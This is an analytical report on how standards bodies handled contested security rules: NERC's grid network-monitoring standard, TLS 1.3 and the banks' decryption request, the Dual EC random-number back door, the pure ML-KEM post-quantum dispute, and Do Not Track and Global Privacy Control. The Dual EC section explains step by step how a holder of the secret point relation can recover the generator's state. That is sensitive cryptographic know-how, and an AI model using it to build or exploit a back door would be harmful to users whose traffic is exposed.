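The first draft amended an existing standard, and the industry overwhelmingly rejected it in January 2024. With six months left, NERC's staff asked for permission to cut the minimum comment period from 45 days to 10, as NERC's *Project 2023-03 Internal Network Security Monitoring (INSM)* (2024) records. The drafting team started a separate standard, CIP-015-1. Ampere Industrial Security's *CIP-015* (2024) reports that the first draft had included systems outside the perimeter that control electronic or physical access. The new standard covered only networks inside the perimeter. A first vote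 on it failed in March, after about 102 companies had commented by Industrial Defender's count, and a revised text passed in April.

The text that passed gave companies further leeway. NERC's *Consideration of Comments* (2024) explains that a company may leave some networks unmonitored if it documents a risk-based reason. The team called continuous monitoring the goal but did not require it, because a requirement would put companies in violation whenever their equipment failed or needed maintenance. Control centres would have three years to comply and other sites five.

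NERC had some grounds for reading Order 887 narrowly. FERC had written that monitoring applied within a trusted zone "such as an electronic security perimeter", and had called that zone the "CIP-networked environment", a new term it did not define. In June 2025, FERC approved the standard in *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025), known as Order 907. It explained that the term also covered the access systems outside the perimeter, and gave NERC a year from the order's effective date to add them.

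NERC supported the extension, but five trade associations opposed it. They argued that companies should use their limited money and staff to protect the networks inside the perimeter, and that more monitoring would produce more false alarms and tire out the people who checked them. They wanted a feasibility study first. FERC replied that an attacker who takes over an access system can enter the perimeter posing as a trusted user. It cited a federal test in which authorised hackers reached an organisation's network through such a system undetected. FERC agreed with the associations that its term was unclear, and specified that the term did not cover a company's whole network.

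NERC started the revision on the day of the order and finished balloting by 5 March 2026, according to the *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard CIP-015-2* (2026) by IESO, Ontario's grid operator. The New York State Reliability Council (NYSRC), which voted yes, recorded the first ballot result in its *NERC Std Balloting Summary* (2026).

| Ballot | Access systems outside the perimeter | Weighted vote in favour | Source |
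|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Included | 15.42% | NERC |
| March 2024 | Left out | 48.52% | Ampere Industrial Security |
| April 2024 | Left out | 76.57% | Industrial Defender |
| January 2026 | Included | 84% | NYSRC |
| March 2026 (final) | Included | 87.33% | IESO |

FERC's order explains only part of the rise in support from 15% to 87%. In January 2024, many voters thought the draft belonged in a different standard, and later versions gave companies more choice about what to monitor. But between April 2024 and March 2026 the standard became stricter and still gained support. By then FERC had made it clear that it would not accept the narrower rule, so voters could no longer fall back on it.

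FERC approved CIP-015-2 on 10 August 2026, and nobody protested. According to Ampyx Cyber's *The FERC Order and the Real Compliance Timeline* (2026), control centres must monitor inside the perimeter from October 2028 and extend this to their access systems from October 2029. At other medium-impact sites the dates are October 2030 and October 2031. Under a single standard on the original schedule, monitoring would have covered the access systems a year earlier at both kinds of site.

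### Rules that arrive late

Attackers can act while the industry is still voting on a standard. The last companies covered by Order 887 won't have to comply until almost nine years after FERC issued it. Mark Henry, an engineer at the body that oversees grid reliability in Texas, cited "historical challenges keeping up with cybersecurity" as a reason to reform the process (Henry (2025), in *Modernization of Standards Processes and Procedures Task Force*).

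In the Order 706 proceedings, a consulting firm, Applied Control Solutions, asked FERC to immediately adopt the security framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) instead of the industry's text. NIST itself suggested using NERC's standards for two or three years while the industry moved to rules based on NIST's. FERC approved NERC's standards and started revisions at once. The Edison Electric Institute warned that companies would stop work on the first version if they knew another was coming. FERC called delaying the revisions unacceptable, but promised not to audit companies on them until the first version was fully phased in.

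Other regulators have not obviously been faster. OSHA took ten years to issue its grain dust rule, and CPSC opened its table saw rulemaking in 2011 and never finished it. FERC approved a binding monitoring standard within two and a half years of asking for one.

NERC is trying to speed up its part of the process. Its board accepted a task force's recommendations in February 2026, and *NERC's MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a simpler ballot, pools of experts and a faster route for urgent projects. These changes would have only a limited effect on a case like network monitoring. Drafting, voting and FERC's reviews took about three years and seven months for the two versions together, and the companies then have five years and two months before the last deadline.

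In July 2026, FERC also ordered NERC to write mandatory standards for data centres and other large computing loads (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*).

### Small sites and shared control

Low-impact systems have lighter duties, and Order 887 did not extend monitoring to them. FERC instead asked NERC to study whether to do so. Supporters of an exemption argue that losing one small plant does little damage and that its owner may have few security staff. Order 672 allows NERC to consider the owner's size. Critics worry that an attacker could reach many small sites at once.

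The risk grows when one company runs many plants remotely. The CIP standards treat a generation control centre as medium impact once it controls 1,500 megawatts. Thirty solar farms of 60 megawatts each could all count as low impact, but the centre that operates all 1,800 megawatts should be rated medium. In 2026 FERC's auditors found shared control centres that companies had rated low impact, and new plants running before their owners had registered them, according to Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* (2026). The problem in those cases may be less the exemption itself than companies applying it to control centres that don't qualify.

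### Compliance paperwork

Companies have complained since 2008 that the rules create paperwork without much security. When FERC proposed that they certify their progress more than once a year, many objected, and San Diego Gas & Electric called quarterly reports burdensome and "paper intensive". FERC settled on a streamlined report twice a year. It also dropped a plan to add cybersecurity to NERC's readiness reviews, accepting that the addition would slow companies down.

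The monitoring standard shows why the complaint persists. It requires companies to have processes for detecting unusual activity, keeping the relevant data and protecting it from tampering. An auditor can check that these processes exist and that the company follows them. The standard does not set the share of simulated attacks that monitoring must catch, so two companies could both comply yet have very different chances of noticing an intruder. FERC wanted this flexibility because networks differ and methods change, and it declined a request to specify encryption for the logs. FERC has been much stricter about which systems the rules cover and about wording that excuses companies from complying than about how well the protections must work.

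## Internet encryption: TLS 1.3 and the Dual EC random number generator

No regulator can send an IETF standard back for being too weak, and no general law requires companies to use one. The IETF nevertheless adopted a strict security rule for TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, and refused banks' request for a way around it. About ten years earlier, ANSI, ISO and NIST had all approved Dual EC, a random number generator that could hide a back door. Since 2025 the IETF has been in a third dispute, over how TLS should protect traffic against future quantum computers.

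### Why a stolen key should not open old traffic

When a browser connects to a bank's website, the two computers must first agree on a secret that nobody listening can work out. Older versions of TLS let them do this with RSA key exchange, in which the browser generates a random secret, encrypts it with the server's public key and sends it. Only the server's private key can decrypt it, and both sides then derive the connection's encryption keys from the secret.

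A server may keep the same private key for years. An eavesdropper who records encrypted traffic now and steals the key three years later can read all of it. A court order can have the same effect. In 2013 an American court ordered the email provider Lavabit to hand over its private keys in an investigation of one user, which would have exposed the traffic of every customer.

Diffie-Hellman key exchange avoids this. Both sides know a large prime number *p* and a base *g*. The browser picks a random number *a* and sends the remainder when $g^a$ is divided by *p*. The server picks *b* and does the same with $g^b$. Each side can then compute the same secret:

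$$(g^b)^a \equiv (g^a)^b \equiv g^{ab} \pmod p$$

An eavesdropper sees both messages, but nobody knows a practical way for ordinary computers to work out *a* or *b* from them when *p* is large enough. The server signs the exchange with its private key to prove its identity, and both sides delete *a* and *b* afterwards. Someone who later steals the private key can impersonate the server but can't recover the deleted numbers. Cryptographers call this property forward secrecy.

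TLS 1.2 offered both methods. In 2014 the TLS working group agreed to remove RSA key exchange from the next version, along with the form of Diffie-Hellman in which the server's *b* stays in its certificate. The IETF published TLS 1.3 in August 2018 with two gaps in forward secrecy. A browser returning to a site can resume with a key from its last visit and skip the new Diffie-Hellman exchange. It can also send "early data" before any exchange, which the standard warns lacks forward secrecy. Large web companies wanted early data because it makes pages load faster.

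Many large firms were still using RSA key exchange when TLS 1.3 banned it, so the standard was stricter than the least willing firms would have accepted. The ban is weaker evidence against the suspicion that committees codify what incumbents already do. Google had made forward secrecy the default for its main services in 2011, and the IETF's 2015 guidelines already advised against RSA key exchange. The ban required little of the leading web companies, and most of the burden fell on firms that had taken little part in the work.

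### The banks ask for an exception

Banks encrypt traffic between their own servers and also inspect it. A typical system sends a copy of the traffic to monitoring equipment that holds the servers' private keys. The equipment decrypts the copy and checks it for malware, fraud, leaked data and faults, without slowing the original traffic. This works with RSA key exchange but not with forward secrecy, because the private keys can then no longer decrypt the traffic.

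In September 2016 Andrew Kennedy of BITS, the technology policy division of an American financial industry association, wrote to the working group's mailing list that the change would cause serious problems for banks. The cryptographer Kenny Paterson refused the request, saying "we're trying to build a more secure internet". He added that Kennedy was late, since the group had settled the question two years before.

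The group also suggested staying on TLS 1.2, recording each connection's keys on the servers, or putting a device in the path that decrypts and re-encrypts everything. The operators objected that TLS 1.2 would eventually become obsolete and that an intruder who controls a server can tamper with what it records. They also objected that devices in the path add delay and can fail, and that a large bank might need them between many layers of servers.

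Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, and four co-authors argued the operators' case in a July 2017 draft titled *Data Center use of Static Diffie-Hellman in TLS 1.3*. Under their proposal, the server would use the same *b* for many connections and give a copy to the monitoring equipment. The scheme would be easy to adopt because clients would need no new software, but a client would also have no reliable way to know that someone else could read the connection. The technique would also work outside data centres. Participants at the IETF meeting in Prague that month were divided over the proposal.

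Two of the co-authors, Russ Housley and Ralph Droms, answered the first objection with a new draft in October. A client would have to ask for monitoring by including an extra field in its first message. The server would reply with the connection's secrets, encrypted so that only the monitoring equipment could read them. Opponents objected that a government or a network owner could require every client to send the field and block those that didn't. At the London meeting in March 2018, the chairs found no consensus to adopt the draft, and the group dropped it.

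### The IETF's positions on wiretapping and surveillance

Opponents of both drafts relied on two IETF documents. In one, RFC 2804 (2000), the IETF's leadership announced that the IETF would not consider wiretapping requirements when writing standards. The leadership took no moral position on wiretapping. It argued that laws differ between countries, that wiretapping features would make protocols more complicated and so less secure, and that anyone who built such features should describe them openly.

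RFC 2804 defines wiretapping narrowly, and one condition is that no recipient knows a third party is receiving the information. A bank that decrypts traffic sent to its own servers doesn't meet this condition, because the bank is the recipient. Opponents made a stronger argument when they said the same mechanism would work just as well for a wiretapper.

RFC 7258, written by Stephen Farrell and Hannes Tschofenig and published in May 2014, followed Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA). It commits the IETF to treating pervasive monitoring (PM) as an attack that protocol designers should make harder where they can. But it also says that "making networks unmanageable to mitigate PM is not an acceptable outcome". Both sides could therefore cite the document. Farrell was one of the strongest opponents of the operators' drafts.

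### The request moves to ETSI

The operators' supporters took the idea to ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, where a cybersecurity committee was already working on protocols for monitoring equipment. ETSI published its variant in October 2018, seven months after the London meeting and two months after TLS 1.3. The variant used the reusable Diffie-Hellman key from Green's 2017 draft. It also disclosed the practice in a field of the server's certificate, but ordinary browsers ignore that field.

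ETSI first named the variant eTLS. The IETF objected that the name suggested a form of TLS, and ETSI renamed it Enterprise Transport Security (ETS) in 2019. The same year, ETS received an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities because it lacks forward secrecy for each connection.

This venue shifting gained the operators little beyond a published standard. The developers of the main browsers and of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, did not add support for ETS, and there is little public evidence that many companies use it. Private use is hard to count, because a server that reuses its key works with any TLS 1.3 client and the traffic may never leave the company's network. The operators had wanted the IETF's approval partly because software makers follow the IETF, and ETSI did not have that influence.

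NIST later addressed the problem without a new protocol. Its practice guide *Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3 within the Enterprise*, completed in 2025, demonstrates several methods for data centres. In one, servers reuse a Diffie-Hellman key for a limited period and share it with monitoring equipment, as in Green's draft. If the company changes the key every week, anyone who steals it can read a week of traffic. In another, each server sends the keys of each connection to a protected store. A stolen key decrypts only one connection, but the store becomes an attractive target. The guide also covers devices on the network path that decrypt and re-encrypt traffic.

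Staying on TLS 1.2 is becoming harder. In November 2026, NIST (2026) announced that it would revise its TLS guidelines so that servers "may" rather than "should" support TLS 1.2. The revision will also deprecate or disallow RSA key exchange in TLS 1.2. These guidelines are for federal systems, but the change will also affect banks that sell to the government or copy its rules. The IETF's refusal has thus become harder on the operators over time, although the methods in NIST's guide give them ways to comply.

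### How Dual EC could hide a back door

Encryption depends on random numbers. If an eavesdropper can predict the *a* that a browser picks for Diffie-Hellman, forward secrecy fails. Computers usually collect a small amount of true randomness and stretch it with a generator, an algorithm that keeps a secret internal number (the state) and uses it to produce a long stream of output. The output must not reveal the state.

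Dual EC, short for Dual Elliptic Curve Deterministic Random Bit Generator, uses points on an elliptic curve. Two points can be added to give a third, and $nQ$ means the sum of *n* copies of the point *Q*. Computing $nQ$ from *n* and *Q* is easy, but working out *n* from *Q* and $nQ$ is infeasible on a curve of the size Dual EC uses.

The standard fixes two points, *P* and *Q*. If the state is *s*, the generator does two things at each step:

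1. It computes $sQ$, takes the first coordinate of that point, drops 16 of its 256 bits and outputs the other 240.
2. It computes $sP$ and takes its first coordinate as the new state.

Now suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number *d* such that $P = dQ$. That person sees one block of output and tries all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits. About half of them correspond to a point on the curve, and one of those points is $sQ$. Multiplying it by *d* gives

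$$d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP$$

The first coordinate of $sP$ is the next state, which lets the person compute all later output until the generator takes in fresh randomness. A couple more bytes of output are usually enough to identify the right candidate.

Anyone who starts with *Q*, picks a secret *d* and publishes $P = dQ$ knows *d*, and nobody else can find it or tell whether anyone has it. Designers can prevent anyone from picking *d* first by deriving *Q* from a published seed with a fixed scrambling procedure. The published standards gave no such derivation for the default points.

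### Who pushed it, and why nobody stopped it

The NSA proposed Dual EC to the ANSI committee writing a standard on random number generators, and supplied the points. In October 2004 John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, asked a member of the committee where the point *Q* came from. The member replied that *Q* was in essence the public key for some random private key, and that the NSA had rejected another way of generating it and told him not to discuss the idea publicly.

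Warnings about Dual EC came before and after its publication. In January 2005 Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone of the Canadian company Certicom filed a patent application that described both the possible back door and ways of preventing it. ISO adopted Dual EC that year. In early 2006 the Norwegian cryptographer Kristian Gjøsteen showed that its output had a slight bias that other generators avoided. NIST still published it in June 2006, and ANSI's version followed. At a conference in August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft explained the relationship between *P* and *Q*. They did not accuse anyone of planting a back door, since they could not show that anybody knew *d*.

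NIST included an appendix on how users could generate their own points, but products that needed federal certification had to use the published ones. The buyers with the most at stake therefore could not use the secure option that the standard described.

Dual EC was also about a thousand times slower than its alternatives, so few companies had a technical reason to choose it. RSA Security made it the default in a toolkit that other companies used to build products. Reuters reported in December 2013 that RSA Security had received $10 million from the NSA in a contract that included making Dual EC the default. RSA Security denied knowingly putting a back door in its products.

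In September 2013, newspapers reported that Snowden's documents described an NSA programme to influence commercial encryption standards, and that an internal memo recounted how the agency had become the sole editor of one. Within days, NIST advised against using Dual EC. It removed the generator from its guidelines in a revision proposed in April 2014 and completed in 2015. Michael Wertheimer, a former NSA research director, later wrote that the agency should have stopped supporting Dual EC as soon as researchers found the possible trapdoor. Nobody outside the agency has shown that the NSA holds *d*, but the circumstantial evidence is strong.

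Someone else also took advantage of the design. In December 2015 Juniper Networks disclosed unauthorised code in its firewall software, and researchers found that one change replaced the company's *Q* with another. Whoever chose the replacement could have known its *d*.

A requirement to derive Dual EC's points from a public seed would have added almost no burden, but it failed because it had no advocate. Several people had seen the problem, but none pressed a sustained objection, so the protections that consensus rules give to a minority never came into play. Neither of the usual suspicions about consensus standards explains this case, since no reluctant firm was holding out for a weaker rule and the leading firms were not using Dual EC when the committee took it up. Outside experts who reviewed NIST's work in 2014 concluded that NIST must be able to assess the NSA's advice independently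 and reject it where necessary. The ANSI committee's discussions were also much less open to outsiders than an IETF mailing list.

### Should TLS allow post-quantum encryption on its own?

Forward secrecy protects old traffic against a stolen key, but not against someone who can work out *a* from $g^a$. A large enough quantum computer could do this, and an eavesdropper can record traffic now to decrypt when one exists. In August 2024 NIST published a replacement, ML-KEM, a key encapsulation mechanism in which one side sends a fresh public key and the other uses it to send back a shared secret. Its security rests on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Nobody knows how to solve these problems efficiently, even with a quantum computer.

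Cryptographers have studied lattice schemes for less time than Diffie-Hellman, so the IETF began by using both. *Post-quantum hybrid ECDHE-MLKEM Key Agreement for TLSv1.3* (Kwiatkowski, Kampanakis and colleagues, 2026) defines three hybrid combinations, each mixing a secret from the lattice scheme ML-KEM with one from an elliptic-curve version of Diffie-Hellman. An eavesdropper has to break both to read the traffic. The IESG (the Internet Engineering Steering Group, which approves IETF documents) recorded in its approval notice that the main controversy was over which combinations to mark as recommended. The IETF published the hybrid standard in August 2026.

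The bitter dispute is over a companion draft, *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3* (Connolly, 2026), which registers three sizes of ML-KEM for use without Diffie-Hellman. The disputed requirement is, in effect, the opponents' demand that every post-quantum connection keep a conventional algorithm as a second layer.

Supporters argue partly that there is demand for ML-KEM alone. The NSA's rules for American national security systems require ML-KEM but not a hybrid. An earlier version of the draft mentioned such regulations, along with smaller keys, less computation and simplicity. *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the industry groups behind Wi-Fi and open mobile networks asked the IETF to publish the draft, and that the body that writes mobile phone standards wanted a stable text to refer to. In *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF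 TLS WG*, a mailing-list discussion, Dukhovni (2026) argued that publication only tells people who have decided to use ML-KEM alone how to do it.

The saving in size is small, so it is a weak argument for dropping the conventional key. At the middle security level the client's ML-KEM key takes 1,184 bytes, and the conventional key in the most common hybrid adds 32, or about 2.7%. Lee (2026), who campaigned against the draft in the same discussion, put the extra computing time at under a millisecond. Another participant objected that Lee had left out the cost of a second migration, which companies will face if they adopt hybrids now and drop the conventional half later. That objection has some force for organisations that replace equipment slowly.

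Opponents point to the risk of an undiscovered flaw. In 2022 two researchers broke SIKE, a candidate in NIST's competition, with an ordinary computer in about an hour. Google and Cloudflare had tried SIKE in real connections in 2019, but as a hybrid, so the break did not expose that traffic. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer, based what he called a blocking objection on this protection. Sardar (2026), in *Analysis of Hybrid Key Exchange and Standalone ML-KEM in TLS 1.3*, also prefers hybrids until someone has a quantum computer powerful enough to make the conventional half useless.

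Supporters accept that hybrids protect against a break in ML-KEM, and Connolly acknowledges this in the draft. The dispute is about the effects of publishing the document. Tanja Lange, another cryptographer, warned that readers would take an IETF document as an endorsement whatever its label. If Lange is right, companies will switch off a low-overhead protection because a purchasing form mentions ML-KEM, and the people whose recorded traffic is at risk will have had no say.

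The history of Dual EC raises suspicion in this argument, since the NSA again favours the option with less protection. The mathematics gives less cause for suspicion this time, because ML-KEM has no fixed pair of points that could conceal a secret relationship. Each new key comes with a fresh public seed, from which both sides derive the large table of numbers the scheme needs. NIST also chose ML-KEM through an open competition. The plausible danger is a weakness that is still undiscovered or that its finder has kept secret.

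Jacob Appelbaum found a connection with Dual EC. In ML-KEM, one side draws random data to create the shared secret, and the other side recovers that data exactly, so a weak generator would expose its raw output to the other side. The working group added a warning to the draft, citing research on Dual EC in TLS.

### How the chairs found rough consensus

The group adopted the draft in April 2025 after a two-week call. Daniel J. Bernstein, a cryptographer who designed the conventional algorithm in the most common hybrid, appealed that decision and later ones. Appeals go from the chairs to the IESG and then to the Internet Architecture Board (IAB).

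| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 October 2025 | The IESG answers Bernstein's first appeal and finds no procedural failure |
| 31 October 2025 | The IESG answers a second appeal about the adoption |
| 7 December 2025 | The chairs close the first "last call" for objections and find no consensus to publish |
| 12–27 February 2026 | Second last call |
| 24 June–8 July 2026 | Third last call |
| 30 June 2026 | The IAB denies an appeal that Bernstein filed in April |
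| 19 July 2026 | The chairs declare rough consensus |
| 30 July–13 August 2026 | The IESG asks the whole IETF for comments |

In December 2025 the chairs conceded on the mailing list that they lacked consensus to publish the document "as is". *Complaint regarding recent TLS chair actions* (2026) argued that the group had answered the question and that asking it again in February was improper. Bernstein (2026), in a message to the list, also complained that the chairs had declared consensus on 28 April. Repeated calls favour the more patient side, as in the waiting contest that Farrell and Simcoe modelled. But the text changed between rounds, and Ivezic reports that one earlier critic, Sardar, considered his technical objections resolved by the eighth version and recorded no opinion on publication.

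More people supported publication than opposed it, but the chairs based their July judgment on more than that count. Joseph Salowey, one of the chairs, wrote that raw numbers alone do not establish rough consensus. Among people who had taken part before or had shown expertise, the chairs put support at "roughly 7/10". That share would satisfy the two-thirds rule in ANSI's example but not ISO's limit of one-quarter opposed.

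Hours later Fabiana Da Pieve, who leads the European Commission's team on post-quantum cryptography, asked for the numbers and the method behind the figure. Salowey answered that the emails were public, that no threshold defines rough consensus and that the chairs would release no further analysis. Ivezic, a security consultant who thinks the outcome is defensible, criticises the chairs for publishing a fraction without explaining how they chose which people to count.

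The chairs had reason to discount some of the emails, because Lee had urged readers of another mailing list to write in before the "vote" closed. According to the reply to Lee, chairs may ignore dozens of people who join in July just to object, which matches Resnick's advice about recruits in RFC 7282. But Kobeissi and Lange were not recruits, and the chairs never publicly explained why they considered each main objection answered. Their implicit answer was that users who want the second layer can use the hybrid standard.

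The appeals settled little of this. They dealt with whether the chairs had acted within the rules and hardly touched the technical disagreement. In its response to the first one, *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft* (2025), the IESG declined to rule directly on whether there had been consensus. After the second, it asked for a fresh evaluation of the adoption call, which also found rough consensus. The IAB judged in June that the chairs had stayed within their discretion. When people began citing that ruling in the third last call, the IAB clarified, in a statement quoted in the *NSA voting* thread, that it took no position on any other matter before the group.

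### Where the ML-KEM draft stands

In *draft-ietf-tls-mlkem-09 ietf last call Secdir review*, Melnikov (2026), a reviewer from the IETF's security directorate, rated the text "Ready" on 12 August. By early November 2026 the draft had passed the IESG and was waiting for an editor to prepare it for publication. It will be an informational document, not a standard. The official registry will mark the three options "N" under "Recommended", which means that the IETF has made no statement about whether the mechanism is suitable. The chairs added that definition to the text in July.

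The opponents won that label but could have gained little else. The registry already listed the three options and some software already supported them, so blocking the document would not have stopped anyone from using ML-KEM alone. An IETF group working on OpenPGP, a standard for encrypted email, was stricter and allowed lattice encryption only in hybrids.

The working group had refused the banks' request in 2018, although the banks could also take it elsewhere. One difference is that a server using Green's method could weaken a connection without the client's knowledge, while ML-KEM alone works only if the client offers it and the server accepts. Browser makers can therefore keep ML-KEM alone out of ordinary web traffic by leaving it switched off.

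## Web privacy: the Do Not Track standard

Browser makers had much less power over Do Not Track than they have over TLS. Do Not Track was a signal a browser sent to ask websites not to track its user, and any website could ignore it. From 2011 to 2019, a W3C working group tried to define what a website should do when it received the signal. The group finished a definition, but almost no company adopted it.

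### One line in a request

When someone opens a news page, the browser also contacts the companies that supply the page's advertisements, buttons and visitor counters. An advertising company can store a cookie with a unique number in the browser and read it again on every other page that carries its ads. The company can then list those pages, perhaps a clinic, a job board and a political magazine, and sell ads aimed at that person.

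Do Not Track added one line, `DNT: 1`, to each request a browser sent to a website. A value of 0 meant the user agreed to tracking, and a missing line meant the user had not chosen. Christopher Soghoian and Sid Stamm built a prototype for Firefox in 2009, and staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) backed the idea in December 2010. Firefox was the first major browser to include it. Microsoft followed in March 2011, Apple in April 2011 and Google in November 2012, according to the technology news site LWN.

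The standard also had to specify what a website should stop doing when it received the signal. Suppose a page shows a shoe advertisement to someone who has sent the signal. The advertising company wants to record that the ad appeared so that it can bill the shoe maker. It also wants to avoid showing the same person the ad ten times and to check that the visitor is not a program generating fake views. Most people would not call any of this tracking, but the company could use the same records to build a profile of the visitor.

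### What counts as tracking

The W3C formed its Tracking Protection Working Group in September 2011. Advertising companies already ran an opt-out programme, in which they stopped using a person's browsing history to choose ads but could keep collecting that history for other purposes. They wanted Do Not Track to mean roughly the same thing, while privacy advocates wanted most of the collection to stop.

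Both sides accepted some exceptions, which the group called permitted uses, but they disagreed about how many there should be and how long companies could keep the data. One example was limiting how often a person sees the same ad. A company can do this by giving each browser a unique number and counting views on its own server, which also gives it a browsing log. It could instead store the count in the browser ("shoe ad: 3") and learn much less. Advocates thought designs like this made unique numbers unnecessary, but companies did not want to rebuild working systems.

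### Microsoft switches it on

In February 2012 the Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), a coalition of advertising trade groups, promised at a White House event that its members would honour a browser signal. It expected this to take about nine months. The promise covered only users who had actively chosen the setting.

On 31 May Microsoft announced that its next browser, Internet Explorer 10, would send the signal by default. More users would then send it, so the promise to obey it would cost more. Suppose an ad targeted with browsing data earns $2 per thousand views and an untargeted one earns $1. If everyone obeys the signal, revenue falls by 5% when 10% of users send it and by 25% when half do.

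Microsoft argued that its setup screen told users about the setting and let them change it. Opponents replied that a signal chosen by the software maker was worthless as evidence of a person's wishes. The working group had already agreed that the signal should reflect the user's own choice. Roy Fielding, an Adobe scientist and an editor of the group's specification, wrote a change that made Apache, a widely used web server, ignore the signal from Internet Explorer 10. Apache's developers later removed the change. In October the DAA announced that it would not require members to honour signals that browsers sent by default.

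Microsoft stopped turning Do Not Track on by default in 2015. The dispute over that default had given advertisers a defensible reason to ignore the signal, but it does not explain why they also ignored it from Firefox users, who had to turn it on themselves.

### The advertisers leave

The W3C brought in Peter Swire, a law professor and experienced negotiator, as co-chair in November 2012. Swire (2013) later gave the group an account of the talks. A meeting in Cambridge in February 2013 dealt largely with a DAA proposal to limit access to a user's lifetime browsing history. In May the DAA's general counsel presented a draft framework, and the whole group, including the DAA, agreed that it had made enough progress to continue. During these months, consumer advocates complained that the DAA's proposals were taking up too much of the group's time.

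The group then had to choose one text to work from. According to the law firm Perkins Coie (2013), the DAA's version would have limited how long companies kept the exact addresses of pages a user had visited, but would have let them keep collecting general interests such as "interested in travel". In July the co-chairs rejected it in favour of a stricter draft and published about 40 pages of reasons. By then the group had spent two years in discussion, exchanged thousands of emails and met in person eight times without reaching agreement.

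Jonathan Mayer, one of the group's strongest privacy advocates, resigned that summer, complaining that it had no clear rules for making decisions. Swire left to join a government review of NSA surveillance. On 17 September the DAA withdrew too. Its letter listed four matters still open after more than two years: the harm the group wanted to prevent, the meaning of "tracking", limits on unique identifiers, and the effect of a user's choice. The DAA also argued that the W3C was built to reach consensus on technology, not on public policy.

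Swire rejected the charge that he had dismissed the DAA's proposals out of hand, but he agreed that the talks had failed. He saw no text that both the DAA and the advocates of stricter rules would actively support. In *Digital Ad Lobby withdraws from Do-Not Track at WC3*, the Center for Digital Democracy, a privacy group, blamed the failure on the DAA's opposition to any system that put consumers in control.

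The DAA's withdrawal makes sense as a bargaining move. In October 2012 it complained that the W3C was straying into public policy. By the DAA's account, the W3C responded with assurances about procedure and pointed to Swire's appointment. The DAA left only after it had lost on the substance. It kept some influence because some of the other advertising associations on its board stayed in the group, according to Next TV's *DAA Exits W3C Do Not Track Working Group*. It announced its own process on browser signals, and in June 2014 it asked the W3C to drop the work altogether (Associations Now, 2014).

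The group polled its members on whether to continue, and it carried on. Microsoft's representative argued in the poll for continuing. According to Consumer Watchdog, a consumer group that took part, two of the three co-chairs wanted to finish the signal before returning to the harder questions.

### The final documents

After the main opponents left, the remaining members agreed on a definition. *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (Doty, West and colleagues, 2019) defines tracking as collecting data about a person's activity across unrelated sites, or keeping or using that data outside the site where the activity took place. A company that receives the signal may still collect data to limit repeated ads, bill and audit, keep its service secure, and fix faults.

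The text on retention is less strict. The group settled the dispute over retention with a process requirement. Companies may keep the data no longer than is reasonably necessary for these purposes, and they must publish the period. One company could choose three months and another three years, and both could claim to comply.

The companion specification for the signal required even less. It precisely defined both how a website could comply with the request and how it could refuse. A website could reply that it was disregarding the request, as long as it explained why in its privacy policy.

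Companies made little use of either document. The W3C closed the group on 17 January 2019, and Jia (2019), writing on behalf of its management, explained that "adoption has not proceeded". The signal specification, *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)*, became a W3C Note, a document with no status as a standard. In it, the group concluded that there had been too little deployment to go further and no sign that more was planned.

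Do Not Track was more popular with users than with websites. In a November 2018 survey by the search company DuckDuckGo, 23% of American adults had switched the signal on. Google and Facebook never honoured it. Yahoo stopped honouring it in 2014, and Twitter, which had announced its support in 2012, stopped in 2017. Medium and Pinterest were among the few well-known sites that still honoured it. Apple removed the setting from Safari in 2019 because trackers could use it to help tell browsers apart.

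### Why it failed

Swire's account shows that the two sides had opposed business interests. That explains why the committee could not agree, but it does not fully explain why nobody complied. Advertisers had already accepted that some users could opt out of targeted ads, and in 2012 they promised to treat a browser setting as an opt-out, but even this narrow version never became normal practice.

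Companies also had no legal duty to obey the signal. Under American law, a company that promises to honour Do Not Track and breaks the promise risks an FTC case for deception, so adopting the standard created a legal risk that ignoring it avoided. In 2013 California required websites to disclose how they responded to the signal, but did not require them to respect it. Many complied by adding a sentence to their privacy policies saying that they did not respond.

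A German case suggests that the effect of Do Not Track depends heavily on the law. In 2023 a Berlin court held that a user's Do Not Track signal can be a valid objection to tracking under European data protection law, and barred LinkedIn from telling users that it ignored such signals. LinkedIn had been free to ignore the same kind of signal in the United States.

The DAA lost nothing by walking out, because if the committee failed, its members could carry on tracking and point critics to their own opt-out programme. A threat to leave is strongest when the remaining members need the leaver to carry out the agreement, and Do Not Track depended on advertisers, whose servers would have had to comply. The banks that lost the argument over TLS 1.3 were in a weaker position because they depended on software makers who followed the IETF.

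Some participants also blame browser makers. Baycloud's *The IABEU's Consent & Transparency Framework fails to meet increasing demand* argues that they hardly tried to build the part of the standard that would have recorded users' consent. Baycloud sells consent software, so it has an interest in the question, but the W3C's final Note also mentions the lack of planned support in browsers. Browser makers could have penalized companies that ignored the signal by blocking their cookies. Apple and Mozilla later began to restrict tracking cookies, without asking a standards body to agree on what tracking was.

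### Global Privacy Control

In 2020 a group of researchers, browser makers and publishers launched a very similar signal, Global Privacy Control (GPC). The browser adds the line `Sec-GPC: 1` to its requests. Zimmeck, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Global Privacy Control (GPC)*, define it as a person's request not to have their data sold or shared. One of the specification's four editors, Justin Brookman, had co-chaired the Do Not Track group and edited its compliance document.

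For Global Privacy Control (GPC), unlike Do Not Track, a legislature had settled what the signal meant. The California Consumer Privacy Act, in force since 2020, gives residents the right to stop a business from selling their personal information. Voters later extended that right to sharing the information for advertising based on activity across different sites. State regulations require businesses to treat a browser signal as a valid opt-out. The GPC specification therefore did not have to define tracking. The law also lets a site keep collecting data for its own use, so GPC offers less protection than privacy advocates wanted in 2013.

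California has enforced the rule against companies in several industries:

| Date | Company | Penalty | Failure involving the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
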